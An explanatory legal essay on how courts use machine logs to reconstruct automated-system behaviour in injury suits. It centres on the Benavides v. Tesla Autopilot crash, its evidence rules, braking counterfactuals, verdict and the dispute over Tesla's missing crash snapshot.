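# How courts have reconstructed what automated systems did in injury litigation

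## What an injured person has to prove, and how courts admit machine records

In lawsuits over automated systems, someone who has suffered an injury or a financial loss blames a machine that was at least partly controlled by its own software. The machines have included cars with driver-assistance systems (software that steers, brakes or accelerates while the human driver must keep supervising), surgical robots, trading programs and the computers that help to fly airliners. Months or years later, courts have to work out what happened from the machine's records and any evidence from engineers, eyewitnesses, experiments, source code and accident reports. They will have to do the same for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools.

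Nearly every injury case involving an automated system depends on what the system did, why it did it, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. An event log, a time-stamped record that a system automatically makes of its own inputs, states and actions, is often good evidence of what the system did, but it may not show why the system did it or whether the harm would have happened anyway.

In a hypothetical crash, a car traveling at 60 miles per hour at night with driver assistance on hits a trailer stopped across the lane. The log shows that the system was steering, that the camera detected an object two seconds before impact, and that no command went to the brakes, but it doesn't show why. The software may have mistaken the trailer for an overhead sign, or it may have identified the trailer correctly but not braked because the driver's foot was on the accelerator, and the log would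 be the same in either case.

Whether the driver would have been hurt anyway depends on arithmetic and assumptions. In two seconds at that speed, a car covers about 176 feet. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 148 feet, so a car that braked the instant the camera registered the trailer would have stopped with 28 feet to spare. If the software had needed half a second to confirm the detection, the car would have hit the trailer at about 20 miles per hour. If the better design had only sounded an alarm, and the driver had needed a second and a half to react, the car would have hit it at 50. These are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different, and each assumes either a car design that was never built or a reaction time that was never measured.

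The same gaps appeared in a real case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance package, engaged. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and went through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), both sides accepted that Autopilot aborted about 1.65 seconds before the collision. The car did not indicate why Autopilot aborted. Mary Cummings, an expert for the injured side, could not tell whether Autopilot had been suppressing the automatic emergency brake or the brake had failed independently. She also conceded that it would be speculative to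 say whether McGee would have been holding his phone in a car without Autopilot.

### Liability, causation and the burden of proof

The plaintiff, the person who sues, can usually choose among several legal theories. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. It concerns conduct, such as how a company tested its software or how a driver watched the road. Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how careful the maker was. A manufacturing defect is an error in making one unit, such as a camera that the factory mounted crooked. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so it is present in every unit. Since every car with the same software version runs the same code, a complaint about how the software behaves is nearly always a complaint about design. Failure to warn is a separate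 theory, which applies when the maker did not adequately tell people about a danger in using the product, even if the product itself was sound.

All of these require causation, which has two parts. The harm would not have occurred but for the defect or careless act, and the link between them must be close enough for the law to count it, which American courts call proximate cause. An injury can have more than one such cause. Tesla argued that McGee's inattention was the only cause of the Key Largo crash, and McGee had admitted to the police that he looked down and ran the stop sign. The Southern District of Florida answered that under Florida law a defect must be a substantial cause of the injury, but need not be the exclusive or even the primary one.

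The plaintiff normally has the burden of proof, the duty to persuade the court of a fact, and loses if the evidence is too weak. In civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. That is far lower than the criminal standard, and a plaintiff need not rule out every rival explanation. But under the Florida rule that the court applied, a judge must direct a verdict for the defendant where the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. In the invented crash, a plaintiff whose case depended on the overhead-sign explanation, and who could show only that it was as likely as the accelerator one, would lose unless the plaintiff could rely on a presumption, a rule that treats a fact as proved until the other side rebuts it.

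The certainty a court demands also depends on the stage of the case. Tesla had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available only when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge accepted that no design change could guarantee that McGee would have left his phone alone, but the plaintiffs did not need such a guarantee to reach a jury. At that stage, it was enough that they had expert evidence that drivers grow complacent with Autopilot and that a stricter system would probably have kept McGee more attentive.

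### Two tests for a defective design

American courts use two tests for a design defect, and Florida law allows a plaintiff to rely on either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. The risk-utility test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. In the Florida court's version, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Neither test makes a manufacturer liable for every injury its product causes, and a design can be lawful without being the safest possible.

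The choice of test strongly affects which evidence is useful, because a log of braking commands is little help in showing what ordinary people expect of a car. The *Benavides* plaintiffs relied on advertising, the name "Autopilot", public statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and McGee's testimony that he thought of the system as a copilot. They also had a survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself. That is weak evidence of what the ordinary driver expected, but it is some evidence that the misunderstanding existed and that Tesla could have known of it. Machine records are still relevant here, but as proof of foreseeable misuse. In three months of ownership, McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention.

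Weighing risk against benefit requires engineering evidence. Someone has to identify a different design and show that it was feasible when the company sold the product and would have made a difference in this crash. The plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which by 2019 would not engage outside its operational design domain, the roads and conditions it was designed for. Autopilot would engage on a two-lane county road, even though the owner's manual said its steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads. Tesla replied that industry guidance for this class of system let the driver decide when to use each feature. A detailed log is much more useful in this kind of argument, because an engineer can use the recorded speeds and detections to calculate what the alternative design would have done.

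Failure-to-warn claims also involve evidence of what the user read and already knew. A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, and in Florida a plaintiff generally cannot blame an inadequate warning that the user never read. An exception applies when the maker's own fault kept the user from reading it. The plaintiffs invoked this exception, arguing that a manual available only on the car's touchscreen was too hard to get at, a question the car's sensor data could not settle.

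### From the machine to the jury

A machine record has to pass several legal checks before an American jury may consider it. A case about a traffic collision illustrates most of them. In April 2019 a tractor-trailer ran into the back of a UPS delivery truck on a Mississippi highway. The UPS driver, Christopher Magee, testified that he had been in the right-hand lane for about half a mile. The other driver said that the UPS truck had pulled out of the median into his path. The UPS truck's telematics system had been recording its position, speed and braking, which should have settled which driver was right.

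The parties got the data through discovery, the pre-trial stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. A court can punish a party that has lost them. UPS produced a table of readings and a two-page disclaimer in which its legal department said the company's own tests had found tolerances that undermine the data's accuracy. When the defendants tried to question a UPS representative about this, the company's lawyer replied that no employee could testify whether the data was reliable. UPS then admitted in writing that it did not know whether the data was reliable.

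The party offering an item must next authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. This requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the table is the data from that truck on that day. For machine output, *Rule 901* of the Federal Rules of Evidence also lets a party authenticate the evidence by describing a process or system and "showing that it produces an accurate result". *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* sets out the text of Rule 902(13), which since December 2017 has let a qualified person's written certification replace a live witness.

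Magee's side filed statements from two UPS employees, but in January 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi found them insufficient and held that the data was not self-authenticating (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion in Limine*). The telematics manager had explained how UPS stored, searched and downloaded the records, but neither employee had addressed whether the system was accurate. The judge allowed the plaintiffs to try again at trial with a better witness. An earlier ruling in the case had held that the disclaimer alone was not a reason to exclude the data.

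It is debatable whether courts should consider accuracy at this stage. The "accurate result" wording combines the question of whether a table came from a given truck with the separate question of whether the truck's sensors were accurate. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay, collected the federal opinions since 2020 that discuss the provision and found nineteen, including the UPS case. In twelve, the evidence was admissible or potentially admissible. Only two of the parties offering evidence had relied on the accurate-result provision; the alternative that came up most often was a witness who knew the system. Nineteen opinions in six years is a small number, and the essay acknowledges that such a search would never find undisputed machine records.

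The rule against hearsay usually does not keep machine records out of evidence. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. But the rule covers only assertions by a person, as the ABA Journal explained in *Google Earth's digital tack, used to show location, wasn't hearsay*. The article reported on *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a case about a man whom border agents had arrested near the Mexican border. Prosecutors typed GPS coordinates into Google Earth, and the program placed a labeled marker on the US side. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the program had made the relevant assertion without human intervention, so there was no "statement" for the hearsay rule to exclude. It treated malfunction and tampering as problems of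 authentication.

By the same reasoning, a speed reading that a car saves automatically is not hearsay, while a technician's typed note that "the brakes seemed fine" is, and needs an exception such as the one for routine business records. Yet a machine cannot answer questions under oath any more than an absent witness can. Furman (2026), in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives that as the reason the hearsay rule is a poor tool for AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination. Courts therefore have to rely on the rules on authentication and experts to catch machine errors.

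### Expert gatekeeping

Jurors can seldom interpret raw data without help, and in Florida a plaintiff must prove a design defect through expert testimony. Excluding the expert may therefore end the case. In US federal courts, under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, the judge decides whether the expert is qualified, whether the method is reliable and whether the testimony will help the jury. State courts often do much the same. A Delaware court first made such a ruling on data from a car's event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash, in a criminal case, *State of Delaware v. Kwarease A. Byard* (Johnston, 2018). The court held a *Daubert* hearing and refused to exclude the expert.

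Rule 702 changed on December 1, 2023, after six years of committee work (Capra 2024, *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*). The party offering an expert must now show the judge that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. The civil burden of proof uses the same phrase, but here it governs whether the jury hears the opinion at all. The amendment also changed the last requirement. The rule used to require that the expert had reliably applied the methods. It now requires that the opinion itself "reflects a reliable application" of them, according to the version reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. A judge can therefore exclude an opinion that claims more than the expert's method supports, even if the method is sound.

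The Supreme Court had applied this standard to questions of admissibility since 1987. According to Furman, however, many courts had been leaving the rule's requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first. The UPS case came eleven months before the amendment and partly reflects that older approach. The court let Magee's accident reconstruction expert testify from the telematics data even though the data had not yet qualified as evidence in its own right. That was permissible, because experts may base opinions on inadmissible material. But under the present text, a judge would have to find, before admitting the opinion, that readings UPS could not vouch for were a sufficient basis for it.

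Courts apply the same scrutiny to software that the expert uses. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) describes a Delaware patent case, *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which a federal court excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a commercial tool had calculated its scores. In a New York trust dispute, *Matter of Weber*, an expert could not recall what he had typed into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his figures. The court tried Copilot and got a different figure each time. Neither case involved a physical injury, but an engineer who runs crash data through analysis software could face the same objection. Courts have a harder problem when a party offers software output without an expert, and a proposed Rule 707 on AI evidence is still under study.

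### Courts outside the United States

Admissibility matters less in English and continental European courts. An English judge normally hears an injury claim without a jury, hearsay is generally admissible in civil cases, and the parties mostly argue about how much weight a record deserves. English experts owe their first duty to the court, whoever pays them, and the judge can order both sides to share one. In France and Germany, the court usually appoints the technical expert, whose report tends to dominate the case. Parties there have traditionally had much weaker rights to demand each other's internal data, so it matters more who holds the log. German judges must also, as a rule, be convinced that a fact is true, which is a stricter standard than more likely than not.

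### What settlements hide

Most civil claims settle, and a settlement usually leaves no public finding about what the machine did. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* gives two examples from the Autopilot litigation. The family of a driver named Huang, who died when his car hit a concrete highway barrier, settled with Tesla on the eve of trial for an undisclosed sum. In *Benavides*, the claim against McGee settled on undisclosed terms, and only the claims against Tesla continued.

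Published rulings are therefore an unrepresentative sample, and it is hard to say which way they are biased. A company that finds a damning log has a strong reason to settle before a judge describes it in public, which would make automated systems look less at fault in the published cases than in the full set. But judges write about evidence mainly when the parties dispute it. Logs that both sides accepted rarely appear in opinions, so the published cases probably make machine records look more troublesome than they usually are. Because settlement terms are secret, outsiders cannot measure either effect.

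## Logs from driver-assistance systems

The claim against Tesla in *Benavides* went to trial instead of settling, so the car's several records of the crash are public in unusual detail. A car with driver assistance stores data about a crash in different places and for different purposes, and each record lacks information that another contains.

### What a car records

The event data recorder is usually part of the computer that fires the air bags, and it saves a few seconds of readings when the car's speed changes abruptly or an air bag goes off. After a 2021 Tesla crash in Texas, federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) repaired a fire-damaged recorder and read its data with help from the recorder's manufacturer. The data contradicted a claim that nobody had been in the driver's seat. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb*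 (2021), the driver's and passenger's seats were both occupied, the belts were buckled, and the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8 percent.

Engineers developed these recorders largely to study how belts and air bags perform. A collision that barely slows the car may not trigger one, even if it kills or severely injures a pedestrian. Tesla's published crash statistics had a similar gap. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* (2025) includes trial extracts in which Mendel Singer, a statistician for the plaintiffs, agreed that a Tesla on Autopilot could hit a toddler without the company counting it as a crash, if no air bag or belt pretensioner fired.

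The driver-assistance computer keeps its own log, which in the Key Largo car included which features were on, which alerts the driver got, whether a hand was on the wheel and what objects the camera software had identified. After the crash, the car automatically sent Tesla a package of this data, known inside the company as a collision snapshot, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the snapshot, and they eventually recovered it from the car's computer. A specialist working for them turned it into a video of the camera view, overlaid with the objects the software had detected and its planned path, which ran straight through the parked Tahoe to where the couple stood.

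Investigators can read an event data recorder with a commercial tool, which US rules require the carmaker to make available. No such rule covers the driver-assistance computer's log. Usually only the manufacturer can decode it, so a plaintiff who wants to know what the cameras detected depends on the company being sued.

### What the rules require

No US rule requires carmakers to install event data recorders, but nearly all do. Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the minimum data that a recorder must store if a maker chooses to fit one in a car or light truck. For years that minimum has included speed, accelerator or throttle position and brake use for the five seconds before the crash, at two samples a second. At 62 mph, a car covers about 45 feet between samples. The recorder must also store the change in speed during the impact, whether the driver wore a belt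 and when the front air bags fired. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, extended the pre-crash period to 20 seconds and raised the rate to ten samples a second, with an original deadline of September 2027 for most makers.

Neither version requires the recorder to note whether driver assistance was on. Since 2021, a separate NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes to the agency if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order does not specify what the car must log.

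United Nations vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries but not the US, require more recording in cars that drive themselves part of the time. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let drivers stop watching the road until the car prompts them to take over. These cars must have a second recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, as well as every takeover request, override by pedal or steering wheel, emergency maneuver and severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where appropriate, a reason. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates to six months of use.

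A court could use such a log to establish who was driving. It would be less useful for explaining why a car failed to brake, because the regulation does not require the recorder to store what the cameras detected, and a one-second tolerance is too coarse for calculating stopping distances. The regulation would not have applied to the Key Largo car even in Europe, because Autopilot required constant supervision. UN Regulation 160 sets minimum contents for ordinary event data recorders that are similar to the American ones, and the European Union has required a recorder in every new car since July 2024.

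### The last 66 seconds at Key Largo

Even the new 20-second US window would not have covered the start of the Key Largo sequence. George McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road. Autopilot's cruise control would not go above 45 mph on that kind of road. According to the order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The car kept steering, and the cruise control would have returned to its set speed if he had lifted his foot. At 12:10.314 on the log's clock (minutes, seconds and thousandths), the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The impact came at 13:16.427, just over 66 seconds later.

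The car shows that alert after six seconds of override. If McGee never released the pedal, he had been pressing it for about 72 seconds when he hit the Tahoe. Tesla's accident reconstruction expert gave the jury a similar figure, 75 seconds, according to a trial report listed in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. The log has no entry for the moment McGee dropped his phone.

The other important entries all fall within the last two seconds. The table below combines the log's times with two distances that Thadani and Siddiqui took from the annotated video: the car detected a vehicle, presumably the Tahoe, at 170 feet and a pedestrian at 116 feet. The court's summary of the facts confirms that the car detected both, along with a stop sign, the stop line and the edge of the road. It gives no distances, so those two figures come from the newspaper's account alone. The conversions between time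 and distance assume a steady 62 mph, about 91 feet per second.

| Time before impact | Distance at 62 mph | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 66.1 seconds | over a mile | Alert that the cruise control will not brake |
| 1.9 seconds | 170 feet | Car detects a vehicle |
| 1.65 seconds | 150 feet | Autopilot aborts, with no cause given |
| 1.3 seconds | 116 feet | Car detects a pedestrian |
| 0 | 0 | Impact |

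Based on these figures, Autopilot aborted about a fifth of a second after the car detected the vehicle. The system may have shut down because it met a situation it could not handle. It may just as well have lost the lane markings where the road ended, in which case the timing was a coincidence. A recorded error code might have shown which explanation was correct.

The order treats as undisputed both that the abort came with a visual alert and that McGee received no other alerts between 12:10.314 and the impact. These statements are not quite consistent, though the second may refer only to warnings about hazards ahead. Both come from the parties' filings, and judges often rely on what the lawyers agree a log shows without examining the log themselves.

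The log still settled many of the facts. Neither side disputed the speed, or that McGee had never pressed the accelerator more than 20 percent of the way down, a level at which Autopilot stays engaged. They also agreed that neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency brake had activated, although both could work at up to 90 mph. McGee had told the police that he hit the brakes the minute he sat up, but the court treated it as undisputed that he did not brake before the impact.

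The log was most valuable on McGee's earlier driving, for which no witness could have supplied the figures. He used Autopilot for 84 to 91 percent of his driving time and received an inattention warning about every ten miles. He was locked out 23 times, roughly once per commute. A lockout was supposed to last for the rest of the drive, but he got around it by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming Autopilot, which took two and a half minutes on average. On the final trip he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have locked him out again.

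A log entry can be accurate but misleading. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, and treated this as evidence that he was in control. But the car checked for hands by measuring the turning force on the steering wheel. By Tesla's own account, McGee was steering with one hand in those final moments and groping for his phone with the other. The sensor could not detect where he was looking, so the log shows him meeting the system's test of attention even though he was looking at the floor.

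### Whether the car could still brake

The main dispute about the car was whether McGee had disabled its automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. The car had two separate braking functions. The cruise control slowed it for traffic ahead, and the automatic emergency brake was meant to act shortly before a collision. The alert at 12:10.314 referred only to the cruise control. The parties disagreed about whether accelerating past the 45 mph limit had disabled both functions, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida left the question to the jury.

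Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's safety features and that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot was still controlling the car's movement. A log with no braking command is consistent with both positions.

The brake might also have stayed off because Tesla had never designed it for this kind of crash. In a deposition played at the trial, a Tesla representative, Eloy Rubio Blanco, acknowledged that in 2019 the emergency brake "would not fire" in a T-intersection collision, according to extracts in CleanTechnica. Tesla likewise argued in its defense that such systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, whereas the Tahoe was parked side-on beyond the end of the road. If that is right, the dispute over the pedal matters less, because the emergency brake would have stayed off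 even if McGee's foot had been off the accelerator. It would also mean that the system worked as designed, which helped the plaintiffs because they were attacking the design.

The word "detected" was also ambiguous. Tesla said that detections of objects outside the lane came from "shadow mode", software that ran alongside the working system to gather data for future features and could not brake or steer. If so, a log entry for a pedestrian does not show that the software controlling the brakes received the information. The entry looks the same either way, so only someone who knows how the program is built could check.

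Shadow mode helps Tesla on malfunction, since the car did not ignore a signal it was supposed to act on. It is less helpful on design, because it shows that the 2019 hardware could detect the Tahoe in the dark. Tesla answered that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for threats that weren't there and risk being hit from behind. According to its motion, no evidence at trial contradicted this. That is one party's description of the record, but the trade-off is real, and the log of a single crash cannot show how many false alarms a more sensitive braking system would have caused on other roads.

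Both sides relied on the annotated video, and their readings of it are compatible. Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the data was "amazingly helpful" because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer pointed out that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending, Thadani and Siddiqui report.

### What earlier braking would have changed

The reported distances allow a rough estimate of what a different design could have achieved. The calculations below are illustrative, and no court adopted them. They assume hard braking on a dry road at 0.8 g, which slows the car by about 25.8 feet per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needs about 160 feet to stop from 91 feet per second.

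If the car had braked fully at detection, 170 feet away, it would have stopped with about 10 feet to spare. If the software had taken half a second to confirm the object and the brakes to build up pressure, the car would have covered 45 feet before slowing and struck the Tahoe at about 29 mph. At that speed, the car would have had less than a quarter of the energy it had at 62 mph. The log cannot show whether the Tahoe, hit at that speed, would still have killed Naibel Benavides Leon. If the car had begun braking only when it detected the pedestrian, at 116 feet, the impact speed would have been about 33 mph even with no delay.

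If the warning had come at 170 feet, a driver who needed a second and a half to react would still have hit the Tahoe at about 55 mph. But according to the owner's manual, the collision warning could monitor up to 525 feet ahead, or 5.8 seconds at the car's speed before braking. A driver warned at that range could have reacted and stopped in about 300 feet. A plaintiff relying on this scenario would have to show that the car could have recognized the danger from three times the reported detection distance.

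McGee's speed mattered more than any of these delays. At 45 mph, the speed the cruise control would have held, the car needs only about 85 feet to stop. With the same half-second delay after a detection at 170 feet, it would have stopped more than 50 feet short of the Tahoe. The estimate therefore supports both sides to some extent. A more capable emergency brake could have prevented the collision or made it much less severe, and it could have done so far more easily if McGee had not pressed the accelerator.

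### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the Miami jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee had already settled, so the split only determined how much of the compensation Tesla owed. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a CarComplaints report, gives Tesla's share as $19.47 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Dillon Angulo, which implies total losses of $59 million and $70 million. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $242.57 million. The $329 million figure in some headlines includes McGee's share of the compensation.

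The percentages do not show whether the jurors thought the emergency brake was still available. They could have blamed Tesla for letting Autopilot run on that road, or for doing too little about a driver it had locked out 23 times, without deciding anything about the brakes. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reads the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted those two theories. It also points out that the result depended heavily on who was suing. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves, and in most states a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have collected nothing. The same log could have led to no payment if McGee had been the victim.

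Tesla asked for judgment in its favor, a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Beth Bloom refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida (No. 26-10858).

The appeal is mostly about what a manufacturer owes the victims of a careless customer, and much less about what the log shows. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on July 9 in support of Tesla, addresses whether Florida law allows liability for a crash that a reckless driver caused by misusing his car, and whether the punitive damages are lawful. A Florida statute requires jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The brief argues that in 2019 hardly any cars restricted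 driver assistance to certain roads or monitored the driver with a camera, and that braking for hazards outside the lane was not standard. If the appeals court agrees that a manufacturer need not guard against a driver who presses the accelerator and looks away, it could decide the case on the undisputed pedal data without settling whether the brake was active. After the filing, the Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending.

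### A floored accelerator in Katy, Texas

The log from a more recent crash showed much more conclusively what the driver's foot was doing. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas. The street ended at a T-intersection, like Card Sound Road, but the car went straight into a house and killed a woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on.

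The driver was right that the software was on, according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla package than Autopilot that still requires the driver to watch the road. But the car's data also indicated that he was controlling the speed, because he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit.

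The Katy crash differs from the one in Key Largo mainly in how far the driver pressed the pedal. McGee's pressure stayed at or below 20 percent, which explains why his car was doing 62 but not why it failed to brake. In Katy, the fully pressed pedal accounts for most of what happened, but it does not explain why the driver pressed it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest he wanted the car to go faster, but they do not show that he was conscious when it sped up. A pedal sensor gives the same reading for a deliberate push and for the weight of an unconscious man's leg, so investigators would need medical evidence to tell the two apart.

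The NTSB's preliminary report did not clear the software, although some press coverage treated it as doing so. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause and said that all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. The pedal data makes it very unlikely that the software chose that speed, but it does not settle whether the car should have accelerated in response to a floored pedal while heading for a house. That is a design question, and some manufacturers already fit systems that cut power in similar situations at low speed.

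The Katy data also became public quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that within four days of the crash, the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy had posted on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. The plaintiffs in *Benavides*, by contrast, waited more than five years for the snapshot of their crash.

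## Missing, deleted and withheld records

The *Benavides* plaintiffs waited a long time for the crash snapshot, which led to a separate dispute over whether Tesla had lost, overlooked or hidden the data. US courts treat these very differently. A company that searched carelessly may only have to pay costs, while one that hid a record risks losing the whole case.

### The duty to preserve evidence

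A company can normally delete its own data. Once it is in a lawsuit, or can reasonably foresee one, it must take reasonable steps to keep anything likely to be relevant, which usually means switching off automatic deletion and telling employees not to throw anything away. The duty probably starts when the maker of a driver-assistance system learns of a fatal crash with the system on, even if nobody sues for years. Injured people have the same duty, so a plaintiff who scraps a wrecked car before the other side can inspect it may face sanctions. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC* (2016) that the rules "do not demand perfection".

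Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge may do when electronic data is lost. It applies only if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep data it had a duty to preserve, and no other source can restore or replace that data. If the loss has damaged the other side's case, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the damage. For example, the judge might order the careless party to pay costs or let the jury hear that the data is missing.

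A judge may impose harsher measures only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data, and even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge may then tell jurors that they may or must presume the missing data was unfavorable to that party, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, which is a win for the other side without a trial.

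Intent to deprive a party of evidence is hard to prove. In *Collins v. AutoZone, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada held an evidentiary hearing and found that the company had spoliated evidence and that this had hurt the plaintiff. But it did not find that AutoZone had meant to deprive him of the evidence, which ruled out an adverse inference. A judge can also leave the question of intent to the jury. Sidley's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd* summarizes a 2022 ruling on data that an automatic process had deleted. The magistrate judge found the defendant at least negligent, made it pay 75 percent of the cost of the sanctions motion, and decided to tell jurors that they could presume the lost data was unfavorable to the defendant only if they found that it had intentionally failed to preserve the data.

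In *WeRide Corp. v. Kun Huang*, a trade-secrets dispute between self-driving car companies, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ended the defendants' defense after they let a 90-day email deletion policy keep running, wiped laptops and moved to a messaging app that erased messages. In *Laub v. Horbaczewski* (2020), a suit against the Drone Racing League, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to impose any spoliation sanctions.

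### What happened to the snapshot

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), now public, describes how Tesla collects and stores crash data. After a crash, the car's Autopilot computer bundles the relevant data into one archive file, compresses it and sends it to Tesla wirelessly. Tesla's system unpacks the archive, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them under two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip.

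The Key Largo car crashed at 9:14 p.m. on April 25, 2019, and uploaded its snapshot immediately. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla's servers confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file removes it from the computer's directory but leaves the contents on the chip until new data overwrites them. Teslas do this routinely, so the unlinking is not evidence that anyone wanted to hide anything.

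About two months later Corporal David Riso, who led the Florida Highway Patrol's homicide investigation, took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service center. One ran the touchscreen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician plugged the touchscreen computer into another Tesla, copied what he could onto Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. One of Tesla's lawyers had arranged the meeting, which suggests that the company already expected a claim and that its duty to preserve evidence had begun.

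Neima Benavides, Naibel's sister, sued in April 2021. In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and for the annotated video that Tesla can make from a snapshot. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had no snapshot. At a hearing in March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any other logs and video that existed, but the two sides could not agree on the wording of a written order. In May 2024 Tesla told the court it had nothing more to produce.

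The plaintiffs got both computers from the Highway Patrol in August 2024. Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting the machine could trigger a software update that would overwrite the deleted files. He instead searched a forensic copy, which left the original unchanged. A forensic copy is an exact duplicate of a chip's contents, including the space marked as free. That October, he found the data within minutes of opening the copy, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash.

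The confirmation was a bigger problem for Tesla than the snapshot because it contradicted what the company had told the court. Tesla conceded that it had possessed the data since the case began. It said it had searched its servers by both identifiers, found no entry under either, and concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that the car had never sent a snapshot. Its lawyer Joel Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He told jurors that Tesla would "never think about hiding" data that helped its defense.

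That point about motive is fair, though the same data also showed that the car had detected the Tahoe and given no warning. The point also doesn't explain the missing index entries. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. But the court found that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along. Both could be true if someone deleted the package or its index entries while the unpacked files stayed elsewhere on the servers, but the court made no such finding.

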